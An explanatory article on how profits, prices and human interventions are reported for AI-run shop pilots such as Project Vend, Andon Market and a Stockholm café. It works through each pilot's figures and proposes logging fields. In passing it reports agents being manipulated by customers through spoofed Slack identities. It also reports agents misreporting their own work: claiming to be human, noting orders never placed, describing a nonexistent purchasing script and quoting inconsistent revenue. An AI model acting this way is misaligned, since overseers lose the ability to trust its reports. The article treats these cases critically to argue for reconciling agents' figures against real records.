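# Numbers and Anecdotes in Reports on AI-Run Shops

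## What an AI-run shop pilot is and what gets reported from it

Since 2025, several companies have let AI systems run small businesses, including office snack fridges, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Such a trial counts as a field pilot when the goods, money and customers are all real. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, first published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending machine, and then put machines in real offices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hosted the first one. *Project Vend*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, gives the company's reasons: a model's economic usefulness depends partly on whether it can work for days or weeks without human intervention, and a small shop is a simple business for testing this.

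Andon Labs was involved in all six pilots described below. The shops differ in name, city and model, but almost everything the public knows about them comes from Andon Labs, Anthropic or journalists. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* calls Andon Labs an "arm" of Anthropic, while Anthropic calls it a partner. More operators will probably have results to report soon. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people have its agents run a business.

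### How such a shop works

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so the operators wrap it in software that passes it incoming messages, lets it call tools such as email, web search or a price-setting system, and returns the results so it can choose its next step. Scaffolding is everything built around the model, including the prompts, tools, memory and procedures.

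Anthropic described the setup of its first shop in some detail and published part of the agent's standing instructions. According to these instructions, the agent owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could also have people at Andon Labs do physical work for an hourly fee. The agent could search the web, write emails, change prices at the self-checkout, talk to customers on the workplace chat program Slack, and keep notes.

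The agent needs its notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a month of shop history does not fit. The agent loses track of old orders unless it has written them down and looks them up. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes an Andon Labs employee who blamed this limit for the Stockholm café's repeated orders of things it already had.

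The agent decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. People did the rest. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and also played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, since its email tool could not send real email. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the agent had a real web browser but no way to pay, so it had to go through a human before buying anything. Andon Labs kept the same check on its other office machines. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes some customers who made a Slack profile identical to an employee's and talked an agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody placed the order, because a person still had to approve it.

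A human intervention is any act by staff that corrects, blocks or replaces one of the agent's decisions. Examples are refusing to place the MacBook order and reminding the agent, as Andon Labs staff did from time to time, that it is supposed to make money. Ordinary labour such as filling the fridge doesn't count.

The phrase "AI-run" is ambiguous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, described the office machine as run by an agent with "no human input", which is hard to reconcile with the set-up that Anthropic published. The San Francisco shop Andon Market raises the same problem. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reported that when the shop's agent recommended dismissing an employee in August 2026, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. In an interview that Slashdot quoted, one clerk said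 it was almost as if he ran the store, next to "an AI that has a checklist". By contrast, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and schedule changes, and claims that no human approved them first.

Both accounts could be true if routine orders go through unseen while people deal with dismissals and broken tools. Finding out how the agent and people divide the work requires the logs. A log is a time-stamped record of what the agent, customers, staff and payment systems did, including messages, tool calls, any reasoning text the model wrote out, checkout records and instructions from the operators. Logs get long quickly. With seven machines, Andon Labs could still read nearly every customer conversation by hand, but found reading everything the models produced unsustainable.

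### The pilots so far

Project Vend phase one ran for about a month in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. It was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius and ran it on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make the agent misbehave from the start.

By late August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry, and its *Safety Report* covers them all together. Six language models had run the machines at different times. Customers at every site tried to trick the agents several times on most days. Andon Labs treated this as free red teaming (deliberate attempts to make an agent misbehave) and conceded that it probably made the pilots less realistic.

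Phase two of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported on 18 December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius gained a customer database, a stock system that showed what it had paid for each item, and two other agents to work with, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash and a merchandise agent called Clothius. The business spread to New York and London, and San Francisco got a second machine. Anthropic judged that one of the most useful changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because the engineers kept changing the set-up and staff had begun to tire of haggling, the improvement over phase one cannot be credited to the newer models alone.

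The two 2025 office reports may also overlap. Agents in both traded under the name "Vendings and Stuff", and both reports describe a CEO agent fond of the word "empire". Adding their incidents together could therefore count some of them twice.

Anthropic also gave Claudius to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* so that reporters could attack the phase one and phase two set-ups in a place the company did not control. The newspaper's reporter agreed to the trial in mid-November, and it ran for three weeks, according to the opening of the article reprinted in Climateer Investing's *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025). Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, put the loss at hundreds of dollars, while Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, put it at more than $1,000.

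Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, was a much larger project. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district and told an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to open a shop for under $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the concept, set the prices, bought the stock and hired the staff, according to a company post summarised in PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Two full-time workers look after the floor, and Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Customers buy things by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. Luna had the shop ready for opening day but had not scheduled anyone to work.

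According to Business Today (2026), Andon Café in Stockholm started on 18 April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and began with a budget of about $21,000 and short instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. Human baristas make the coffee and take instructions over Slack. The café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

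### Figures and incident narratives

Reports on these pilots use two kinds of evidence, figures and incident narratives. Figures are numbers about the business or the agent's conduct, such as sales, prices, stock, or how many discounts it gave. An incident is an event in which the agent acted in a way its operators did not intend. An incident narrative is a written account of a single incident, usually with quoted messages.

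The phase one report has good examples of both figures and narratives. One figure is the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, which Claudius raised from $2.50 to $2.95. Anthropic adds that this was the only time the agent raised a price because of high demand. One narrative is about the staff discount. An employee asked Claudius why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius praised the point, announced a plan to drop discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

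The citrus figure is exact, and anyone with the log could quickly confirm it, but it does little to explain why the agent left other prices alone. The discount story comes closer to a cause because it records the agent agreeing with a criticism and then carrying on as before, which a price list would not show. The story doesn't show how often such things happened. To judge that, a reader needs the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, counted in days, orders or conversations. Anthropic gave the rough length of phase one but no count of orders or conversations. The same information is missing for the report's longest narrative, in which Claudius claimed for a day or so to be human.

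Figures can have the same problem. After the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, arrived in phase two, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but Anthropic did not publish the starting numbers, so readers can't tell whether discounts fell from 500 or from 20. The report's figures on requests for lenient treatment of customers are more useful. Seymour Cash refused over a hundred and approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals.

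The stories also contain numbers, but figures in quoted messages were written by the model and may not match the accounts. In one message that Anthropic quoted, Seymour Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, gave revenue so far as $2,649.20, and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80, about $64 more.

### What each report published

Net value, which Anthropic charted for phase one, is the shop's cash plus the value assigned to its stock, minus what it owes. Readers can estimate such values from a chart but cannot recompute them, so the table separates figures stated in the text from those shown only in charts. The last column covers only full logs, not quoted excerpts.

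| Pilot | Who reported | Figures given in words | Only as charts | Episodes told | Full logs released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Anthropic | Single prices and offers; no total for sales or profit | Net value over time | One long, about six brief | No |
| Seven office machines | Andon Labs | Over $14,000 in total sales, six models, over 500 users; no profit figure | None | Eight numbered examples, a few more in passing | No |
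| Project Vend, phase two | Anthropic | Changes in discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits | Profit over time; units sold and margins for the top 15 products | Four at length, several in passing | No |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Stern; other press | Size of the loss | Unknown | At least two | Unknown |
| Andon Market | Andon Labs, the agent's own post, press | Budget, rent, spending on stock, early revenue, later cash balance | Unknown | At least four, mostly through the press | Unknown |
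| Andon Café | Andon Labs, press | Budget, early sales, cash left | Unknown | At least four | Unknown |

None of the three reports (Anthropic's two and the *Safety Report*) gives sales, costs and profit together for one stated period. Andon Labs published a sales total and noted that it was not profit, while Anthropic plotted profit as a line but left out total sales. The three reports therefore cannot be compared directly, even though the same company serviced the machines in all of them.

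Most of the figures for the two 2026 shops reached the public through interviews. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent around $15,000 on inventory, on top of rent of about $7,500 a month, and taken in $2,000 in revenue. The café had earned 44,000 SEK (about $4,659) two weeks after Andon Labs handed it to the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An Associated Press story carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) put sales since the mid-April opening at more than $5,700. The café's best-known episodes, including an order of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, come from Andon Labs' own post, which Willison (2026) quoted and criticised in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

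Andon Market is the only pilot in the table known to show its sales publicly. Monitors inside the shop display all of them to the exact dollar, according to SFGate's account of a visit, which Slashdot excerpted. A visitor could therefore compile a record of revenue over time without asking the company, but it wouldn't include costs.

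## Working out whether the shop made money

A shop makes a profit when its sales over a period exceed everything it spent to make them. Reports on AI-run shops mostly publish figures that are easier to collect, such as sales to date or the account balance. A shop that takes $1,000 in a week for goods that cost it $1,200 has made a loss despite healthy sales. A shop that spends its whole budget on stock on opening day has an empty account but hasn't lost any money yet.

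Accountants work out whether a shop made money with a profit and loss statement, which starts with sales and subtracts costs line by line. None of the reports on the six pilots includes one, though the data for one seems to exist for Andon Market. A post that Andon Market published in the name of its agent, Luna, lists a bank account, procurement, inventory and sales data among the tools Luna can use, and mentions data on the cost of goods.

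### The lines of the statement

Sales are what customers paid for goods they received during the period, so money paid in advance doesn't count until the goods arrive. This matters for Claudius, which took pre-orders for speciality items in phase one and could create payment links in phase two to collect money before ordering. If a customer pays $100 in June for a metal cube that arrives in July, June's cash rises by $100 but the sale belongs to July. Sales also exclude any sales tax in the price, since the shop collects it for the state.

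Refunds and store credits are subtracted next. A refund cancels a sale, and a store credit means the shop owes the customer goods until the customer spends it. Anthropic reported that refunds tripled and store credits doubled under Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent of phase two, so the shop's sales could look much better before these deductions than after them.

Cost of goods sold is what the shop paid for the items it actually sold, which is usually different from what it paid its suppliers in the same weeks. With a stock count at each end of the period, the calculation is:

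cost of goods sold = stock at the start + purchases − stock at the end

A shop that starts with $200 of stock, buys $900 more and ends with $400 has used up $700 of goods. If it sold them for $1,000, it made $300 before any other costs. The cost of the goods should include delivery charges on purchases. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours and, according to PYMNTS, wasted $106 on delivery fees.

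The formula treats everything missing from the shelf as sold, including anything spoiled, stolen or given away by the agent. Waste therefore needs its own line, especially in a café, where much of the stock goes off within days. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a menu of avocado toast, sandwiches and buns. Canned food lasts longer, but it can also be worthless to the café. Mona bought about 50 pounds of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and the baristas put them on display as a joke. Valuing them at the purchase price makes the café look richer than it is.

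Wages and rent come next, and the shop pays both even if nobody buys anything. An AI-run shop also pays for model usage, which an ordinary shop doesn't. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long, and an agent uses tokens for everything it reads and writes. Checking stock, messaging staff and rereading notes all cost money, even on a day without customers.

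Staff help is harder to price. In phase one Claudius could ask Andon Labs questions for free but had to pay for physical work. The instructions Anthropic published have a placeholder where the hourly rate should be, so outsiders can't work out what the labour cost the shop. In phase two the agents still needed a lot of human support, some of it to get them out of bad deals with customers. An operator can estimate the cost of this help by logging the hours and multiplying them by an ordinary wage.

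Accountants spread one-off set-up costs, such as a $12,000 fit-out, over the time the shop will use them. Over a three-year lease, that fit-out would come to about $333 a month. Charging it all to the first month would make that month look terrible and every later month look too good. Equipment works the same way. Anthropic says it became much easier for its merchandise agent, Clothius, to make a profit on tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid for the machine. If Andon Labs paid, the cubes look more profitable than they were.

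There are good reasons to leave some of these costs out. Someone judging whether the agent is good at buying and selling should look at the costs it could control, and Claudius couldn't control what its tokens cost. Engineers' time spent rebuilding the software is arguably research spending, which a finished product wouldn't need. But anyone deciding whether to open an AI-run shop would have to pay for the model and for people to step in when it fails. The easiest solution is to report the result both before and after the costs the operator absorbed, and to list those costs.

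Even a complete financial statement leaves out sales that never happened. An Anthropic employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. The missed $85 does not appear in any accounts, and readers know about it only because Anthropic told the story.

### Why cash, net value and profit differ

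Suppose a shop starts with $1,000 in cash, buys ten metal cubes for $80 each and has already agreed to sell them for $60 each. It will lose $200, but when the loss shows up depends on which measure the operator watches.

| Moment | Cash | Net value, with stock at purchase price | Net value, with stock at agreed selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| After buying ten cubes | $200 | $1,000 | $800 |
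| After selling five | $500 | $900 | $800 |
| After selling all ten | $800 | $800 | $800 |

Measured by cash, the purchase looks like an $800 loss. Net value with stock counted at its purchase price shows no loss until the cubes start to sell. Valuing the cubes at what customers have agreed to pay is the most cautious method, and it shows the loss on the day the shop bought them. All three measures agree once the stock is gone, but a running shop almost never sells all its stock.

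Profit and net value are closely related:

profit = net value at the end − net value at the start − money the owner put in + money the owner took out

The third term is easy to forget. If Andon Labs gives a struggling shop $5,000, the shop's cash and net value both rise by $5,000, but its profit doesn't change. The formula also leaves out any cost the shop never paid, so if Andon Labs covers the wages, they don't reduce the shop's net value.

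A cash balance can still be a fair score in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model a simulated vending business for a year and ranks the models by the money in the account at the end. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs. The balances are comparable because every model runs the same simulation for the same length of time, whereas the real shops opened at different times, with different budgets, and had different costs paid for them.

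### The two Project Vend charts

For phase one, Anthropic plotted Claudius's net value over time and explained only the steepest fall. Claudius had bought a lot of metal cubes and was going to sell them for less than it had paid.

Anthropic didn't publish its rule for valuing stock, but judging by this caption, it probably valued the cubes at their selling price or at nothing. If it had used the purchase price, buying the cubes would have left the line flat, as in the third column of the table above, but the line dropped. The difference between using the selling price and using nothing could be large, because a shop that counts its stock as worthless looks poorer after every delivery, even a sensible one.

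The chart supports the claim that the shop lost money over the month. It can't show how much of the loss came from the cubes, and how much from discounts, free items or fees for Andon Labs' labour. It also doesn't appear to include rent for the space in Anthropic's lunchroom or the cost of running the model. Including either would make the loss bigger, so the shop would still have lost money.

In phase two the same omissions matter more, because Anthropic reported an improvement. It plotted profit over time "combined across all locations" and marked when the customer database, the second San Francisco machine, and the New York and London locations were added. According to the caption, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the later part of the phase. A profit margin is profit divided by sales, so a week with $20 of profit on $200 of sales has the same margin as a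 week with $200 on $2,000.

Anthropic did not define profit for this chart. If it means sales minus the cost of goods, a run of positive weeks shows that Claudius had stopped selling below cost. That is progress, and it fits with Anthropic's changes, which let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. But those weeks don't show that the business could have covered all its costs, since somebody still had to stack the shelves in three cities. Anthropic thanked Andon Labs and two other people for doing so.

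Adding the locations together can hide a loss at one of them. If New York made $200 in some week and San Francisco lost $150, the chart would show a $50 profit. Opening new machines can also raise total profit without the agent getting any better at its job. Anthropic could easily have plotted a separate line for each location, which would have let readers see whether the original San Francisco machine improved.

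A report should also give sales alongside profit, because in a short test a shop that does very little can lose less money than one that makes sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a later test in which models start real online businesses, lists the number of sales and the loss for each business. One, called Tacky & Bright, had no sales and had lost $95. Another, Santa Picked Up, had four sales and had lost $177. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all 15 businesses lost money and that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on average profit, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

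### The Stockholm café

The café has more published figures than any other pilot, but they come from different dates and measure different things. The 44,000 SEK (about $4,659) from its first 14 days is roughly $333 a day.

Two unusual deals may account for a good part of this. A customer paid Mona $952 for 300 QR codes redeemable for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. At the exchange rate PYMNTS used, these come to about 9,000 SEK and 3,000 SEK. PYMNTS doesn't say whether the 44,000 SEK includes them. If it does, they made up 27% of the total, and ordinary sales were nearer $242 a day.

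The deals also show why it matters when a shop counts a sale. The customer who bought the codes paid 9,000 SEK in advance for 300 coffees at 30 SEK each, and that money becomes sales only as people redeem the codes. The pastry money covers about 13 weeks, so roughly 460 SEK of it belongs to the first two weeks. If both payments are in the total, the café had earned between about 32,500 and 41,500 SEK by the end of those two weeks, depending on how many codes people had redeemed.

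Readers need to know the costs to work out the profit, and the 14-day figure comes with almost none. A rough calculation shows that money was tight. If the two baristas each worked 40 hours a week, the full 44,000 SEK comes to about $29 per hour of their work, which had to cover their pay, the ingredients, the rent and the model. Without the two deals, it would be about $21.

#### What the budget figure means

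The Associated Press gave a second set of figures in early May 2026. Its story, reprinted in Daily Sabah as *Meet Mona* (2026), reports sales of more than $5,700 and a budget of more than $21,000, of which less than $5,000 was left. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The sales figure fits the earlier one, since it implies roughly the same daily sales over a few more days.

The story does not say whether the café's takings went into the budget. If Andon Labs kept them apart, the café had spent at least $16,000 and taken in $5,700, so it was about $10,300 down in cash. If the takings went into the same account, the café had spent those too, so it had spent at least $21,700 and was at least $16,000 down.

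| | Takings kept apart | Takings paid into the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | at least $16,000 | at least $21,700 |
| Fall in cash after sales | about $10,300 | at least $16,000 |
| Other spending, if the budget also paid a $13,000 deposit | about $3,000 | about $8,700 |

The last row may be the most important. Mona read the lease, found a deadline for a $13,000 deposit, and listed it among the urgent items on its first task list. PYMNTS doesn't say who paid the deposit or on what terms. A deposit for premises normally comes back when the tenant leaves, so an accountant would record it as something the café still owns. If the deposit came out of the budget, most of the missing money wasn't a loss.

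Two publications were less careful with these numbers. Landymore wrote that the café had spent more than $16,000 of its budget and blamed needless supplies. That makes Mona look reckless, but 6,000 napkins and some gloves are unlikely to have cost nearly that much. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* attributed the entire $16,000 to start-up costs, which excuses nearly all of Mona's spending, although the Associated Press had said only that "much" of it went there.

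According to NDTV's *From Hiring Baristas To Creating Menu, This Stockholm Cafe Is Completely Run*, a large screen in the café shows its revenue and balance in real time, so anyone who buys a coffee can check whether both numbers go up.

#### From July to November

In July Andon Labs put the café's sales at $9,000 and its payments to suppliers at $15,000. The $6,000 difference is not a reliable measure of the café's loss, because payments to suppliers include goods still in the storeroom and possibly equipment. The cost of goods sold could be well below $15,000. But the payments also exclude wages, rent and model usage, which could easily exceed the value of the leftover stock.

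The July figures are more useful when compared with those from May. If the $9,000 counts everything since the opening, the café sold only about $3,300 worth between early May and July. That is around $40 to $60 a day, depending on the exact date, down from more than $330 a day in the opening weeks. Curiosity and the two deals had probably inflated sales at the start.

The shop's $21,000 budget plus $9,000 of sales, less $15,000 for suppliers, leaves $15,000 for everything else. If the $13,000 deposit came out of that, the remaining $2,000 was not enough to pay two baristas and the rent for more than two months. In that case, either Andon Labs had added money or it was paying some of the biggest costs itself. It quite likely paid the wages, because it formally employs the baristas.

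By November, Tuutti reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of them model usage cost as much as the day's revenue or more. That left no revenue to pay for coffee beans or anything else. Ten purchases at an assumed $6 each would bring in $60, so even a modest model bill could use up a day's revenue. A cheaper model might solve this problem, but the café would still have only about $60 a day to pay its staff.

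Here is what each of the published figures covers:

| Line | First 14 days | Early May | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44,000 SEK | over $5,700 | $9,000 | fewer than ten purchases on most days |
| Refunds and credits | unclear if deducted | unclear if deducted | unclear if deducted | unclear if deducted |
| Cost of goods sold | left out | mixed into spending | mixed into supplier payments | left out |
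| Wasted stock | left out, apart from $106 in delivery fees | mixed into spending | mixed into supplier payments | left out |
| Wages | left out | unclear | left out | left out |
| Rent | left out | unclear | left out | left out |
| Model usage | left out | unclear | left out | equal to sales or higher on many days |
| Unpaid staff help | left out | left out | left out | left out |
| Set-up costs | left out | "much" of the spending | perhaps some equipment | left out |

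No column contains enough figures to calculate a profit. There is still strong evidence that the café loses money, because the November sales are so small and including the missing costs could only worsen the result. The size of the loss is unknown, so a careful report would say that the café was running at a loss in November without giving a dollar amount.

### Andon Market

Andon Market pays about $7,500 a month in rent, so the $2,000 of revenue its founders reported on Good Morning America would cover around eight days of it. They had spent $15,000 on stock by then. Some of that stock was still on the shelves and would sell later, so the $13,000 difference between stock spending and revenue isn't the shop's loss.

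Nobody has published the wages of the two full-time workers. If each earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, together they would cost about $6,900 a month before payroll taxes. Rent and wages would then total about $14,400 a month. If the shop pays half the selling price for its goods, it has to sell nearly $29,000 worth a month, or $960 a day, to cover rent and wages. Model usage would be an additional cost.

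The other published figure is the balance. When a reporter from SFGate visited in September, the $100,000 that Luna started with was down to $60,000, according to the account that Slashdot excerpted. A loss of $40,000 in five months sounds plausible for a new shop, but the number doesn't fit the known costs very well. Five months' rent alone is $37,500. Adding the opening stock and the assumed wages gives this:

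| Item | Five months |
|---|---|
| Rent at $7,500 a month | $37,500 |
| Opening stock | $15,000 |
| Wages, at the assumed rate | about $34,700 |
| Total | about $87,200 |
| Fall in the balance | $40,000 |
| Sales needed to explain the difference | about $47,200 |

Sales of $47,200 would be over $300 a day, but the reporting suggests much less. SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far behind the cost of tokens. When a reporter from *IEEE Spectrum*, a technology magazine, spoke to a clerk about an hour into his shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything. These are single visits, and the shop could do better at weekends. Still, it is more likely that the $60,000 leaves out some large cost. Wages are the obvious candidate, because Andon Labs formally employs the workers.

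If so, the fall of $40,000 understates what the shop has cost Andon Labs. It may also overstate part of the loss, since it counts any unsold stock as money lost. A published, dated reading from the monitors that show the shop's sales to the dollar would narrow this down. It would help even more if Andon Labs said which bills are paid from the balance.

The shop's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, comes to $270,000, well over twice Luna's budget. The remaining $60,000 would pay the rent for eight months. Rent the shop hasn't paid yet doesn't appear in its cash balance, but it affects whether the business can survive.

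### Checking the agent's own bookkeeping

Some figures in reports on these pilots come from the agents. An agent can misstate the shop's finances by copying a number wrongly, using an old total or making up a figure, and the result looks like a number from the accounts.

For example, Seymour Cash's message about its quarterly target, quoted in the previous section, implies two different revenue totals. The stated revenue of $2,649.20 fits the 17.7% progress it reported, but the stated gap to the target fits revenue of $2,712.75, which is $63.55 higher. Seymour Cash may have taken one number from a newer record than the other, or it may have subtracted badly. The message doesn't show which total was correct, or whether either was.

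A trade site then reported the $2,649.20 as the revenue of all the locations, which were in three cities. The agent's message gives the figure as a running total towards a third-quarter target, with no date and no list of machines, and the total was unchecked. The phrase about all locations combined comes from the caption of Anthropic's profit chart, which shows a different measure over a different period, and the site may have put the two together. Anthropic could have prevented this by printing the real revenue total beside the quotation.

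Other messages are obviously useless as financial records. After Seymour Cash spent a night chatting, Anthropic found it celebrating a rise from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although the shop had machines on only two. Journalists are unlikely to report the infinite pipeline as a result, but they might report the $527, which looks plausible and has no better support.

Luna's statements are calmer but just as hard to check. Thirteen days after the opening, it posted that revenue was growing, without giving a figure. Almost any new shop could say this, since total revenue falls only if customers get refunds, and a rise in daily revenue could be as small as $50 to $60. Luna also told Sherwood News that the margin on its goods covers rent and operating costs "and hopefully profit". That is how a shop is supposed to work, but with $2,000 of early revenue and $7,500 of monthly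 rent, it can't have been true of the opening weeks, and the balance in September suggests that it still wasn't true by then.

Operators should reconcile every figure from an agent with payment records before publishing it, which means matching two records of the same money and explaining each difference. For sales, the operator compares the agent's total with what the checkout system and payment company recorded for the same dates. Refunds, advance payments and sales made just after midnight explain many gaps. The operator checks costs against supplier invoices and bank payments. A person has to count the stock, because the agent's inventory figures could also be wrong.

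An error by Claudius in phase one shows why the shop's records have to be checked against its bank account. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up on Venmo, a payment app. Money sent there would not have reached the shop. If Claudius had recorded those orders as paid, its books would still have balanced, and only the shop's real account would have shown that the money was missing.

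Sometimes the records needed to check a figure in an agent's message no longer exist or cover different dates. The report can still quote the figure, as long as it says that the agent wrote it and nobody has confirmed it. The figure shouldn't go into a table, a headline or a profit calculation.

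## Recording prices, stock and human interventions

An operator can check an agent's figures only against records kept at the time. The checkout, the bank and the software around the agent produce most of these automatically. Stock counts and notes on what staff did are the most likely to be missing, because a person has to make them.

### What each record can answer

The checkout record lists the time, item and price of every sale, but not why an item cost what it did. A history of price changes helps if each entry gives the reason as well as the old and new prices. Anthropic could attribute the Sumo Citrus increase from $2.50 to $2.95 to high demand only because somebody knew the reason. From the two prices alone, a more expensive delivery would have been an equally plausible explanation.

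The history should also include the price customers saw on the shelf. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* describes a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* that Luna offered at Andon Market for $48, although a label underneath gave the regular price as $25. Luna's price list would contain only the $48. A customer who saw both prices might well put the book back, and the reason would not appear in the sales data.

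In the office shops, customers bargained with Claudius on Slack before checkout, and it let many of them talk down prices it had already quoted. If it quoted $100 for a cube and a customer talked it down to $75, the checkout shows an ordinary $75 sale. The discount is visible only if the shop kept the original quote. Quotes that led to no sale are also worth keeping, since they are often the only record of a customer who gave up.

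A purchase order should give the supplier, the items, the cost, the delivery fee, the promised date and, later, the date the goods arrived. The agent's notes can't replace this record. Lichtenberg describes an agent called Vendo, which Andon Labs set up to buy supplies for a conference and opened to about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters. Vendo lost track of several orders and noted that it had bought items when it hadn't, so anyone following its notes would have thought it was on schedule. It then ordered everything the night before.

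The notes are still worth keeping because the agent acts on them. A false note that an order has gone out can explain why the agent never placed it.

Stock counts show what is on the shelves. Between counts, software can estimate the stock by subtracting sales from deliveries, but the estimate is wrong whenever something leaves without a sale. During phase two of Project Vend, an employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Software that tracked only deliveries and sales would still have listed those items as in stock, so Claudius would have had no reason to reorder them.

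An agent's tool calls show what it did, which may differ from what it told people in its messages. Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it dealt with Amazon. The agent described a script that logged in, filled the cart and stopped at the final confirmation page, and gave the script's name and inputs, but no such tool existed. Someone who read only the messages would find this account plausible, and only the list of tool calls would show that none of it had happened.

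### One event, field by field

An entry should hold enough to reconstruct a decision without searching through other files. In this invented example, a customer asks for a metal cube that costs the shop $80:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 15:42 | Putting events in order |
| Location | San Francisco, machine 2 | Comparing machines |
| Model and instructions | Model name, prompt version 14 | Telling a change in the set-up from a change in the shop |
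| Trigger | Link to the customer's Slack message | Finding out what the agent was responding to |
| Proposed action | Sell one cube for $60 | Judging the agent's own decision |
| Unit cost at the time | $80 | Spotting sales below cost |
| Human intervention | Operator rejected the price as below cost | Counting interventions and their reasons |
| Final action | Sold one cube for $95 | Matching the entry to the checkout |

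Without the proposed action and the intervention, this entry would record a sale with a 16% margin, and the agent would get the credit. The same problem arises when people sometimes take over a robot's controls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, recommends recording what the robot was going to do, what happened, and why the person took over. It counts a task as assisted if a person stepped in at any point, even if the robot finished the job alone.

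Every entry should include the model and its instructions because operators keep changing them, as Anthropic did throughout phase two. Schäfer reports that Andon Labs lists Andon Market's models and prompts on its website, which makes changes easier to follow there than in most pilots.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks logs for a similar set of fields: a system ID, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's ID and any risk flags. It also flags logs that don't identify the system's version or that cover only a sample of events. These checks are for systems the Act treats as high-risk. An office fridge almost certainly isn't one, but the list is a sensible minimum. A shop would have to add prices and costs, and should keep its logs for longer than the six months *ComplianceAtlas* treats as the legal minimum.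 Andon Market opened in April 2026, so under a six-month rule it could have lost the records of its opening weeks by November.

### Measures a shop can calculate

With these records, an operator can work out some simple measures of how well the agent runs the shop:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of sales below cost | items sold for less than they cost ÷ all items sold |
| Margin per product | (sales of the product − cost of the units sold) ÷ sales of the product |
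| Discount rate | money taken off quoted prices ÷ value of those sales at quoted prices |
| Days out of stock | days a product was unavailable ÷ days the shop meant to offer it |
| Late orders | orders that missed their deadline ÷ all orders with a deadline |
| Interventions per week | human interventions ÷ weeks of operation |

A shop can lose a lot of money even when only a small share of its sales are below cost. Suppose it sells 95 snacks at a profit of 50 cents each and five cubes at a loss of $20 each. Only 5% of its sales are below cost, but it makes $47.50 on the snacks and loses $100 on the cubes. A report should give the total loss on sales below cost along with the percentage.

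Margins help show whether a price change was a good idea. Anthropic didn't publish what Claudius paid for the Sumo Citrus. If each one cost $1.50, raising the price from $2.50 to $2.95 increased the margin from 40% to 49%, and the profit on each fruit from $1.00 to $1.45. Claudius could then have lost up to 31% of its citrus sales without making less money. To find out whether sales fell by more than that, Anthropic would need the number sold per day before and after the change.

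In phase two, Clothius made hats with the shop's own brand name on them, and the shop sold them very cheaply. Anthropic said it was "not entirely sure why". The quotes, the purchase order and the agents' messages about the hats would probably explain the price and the margin.

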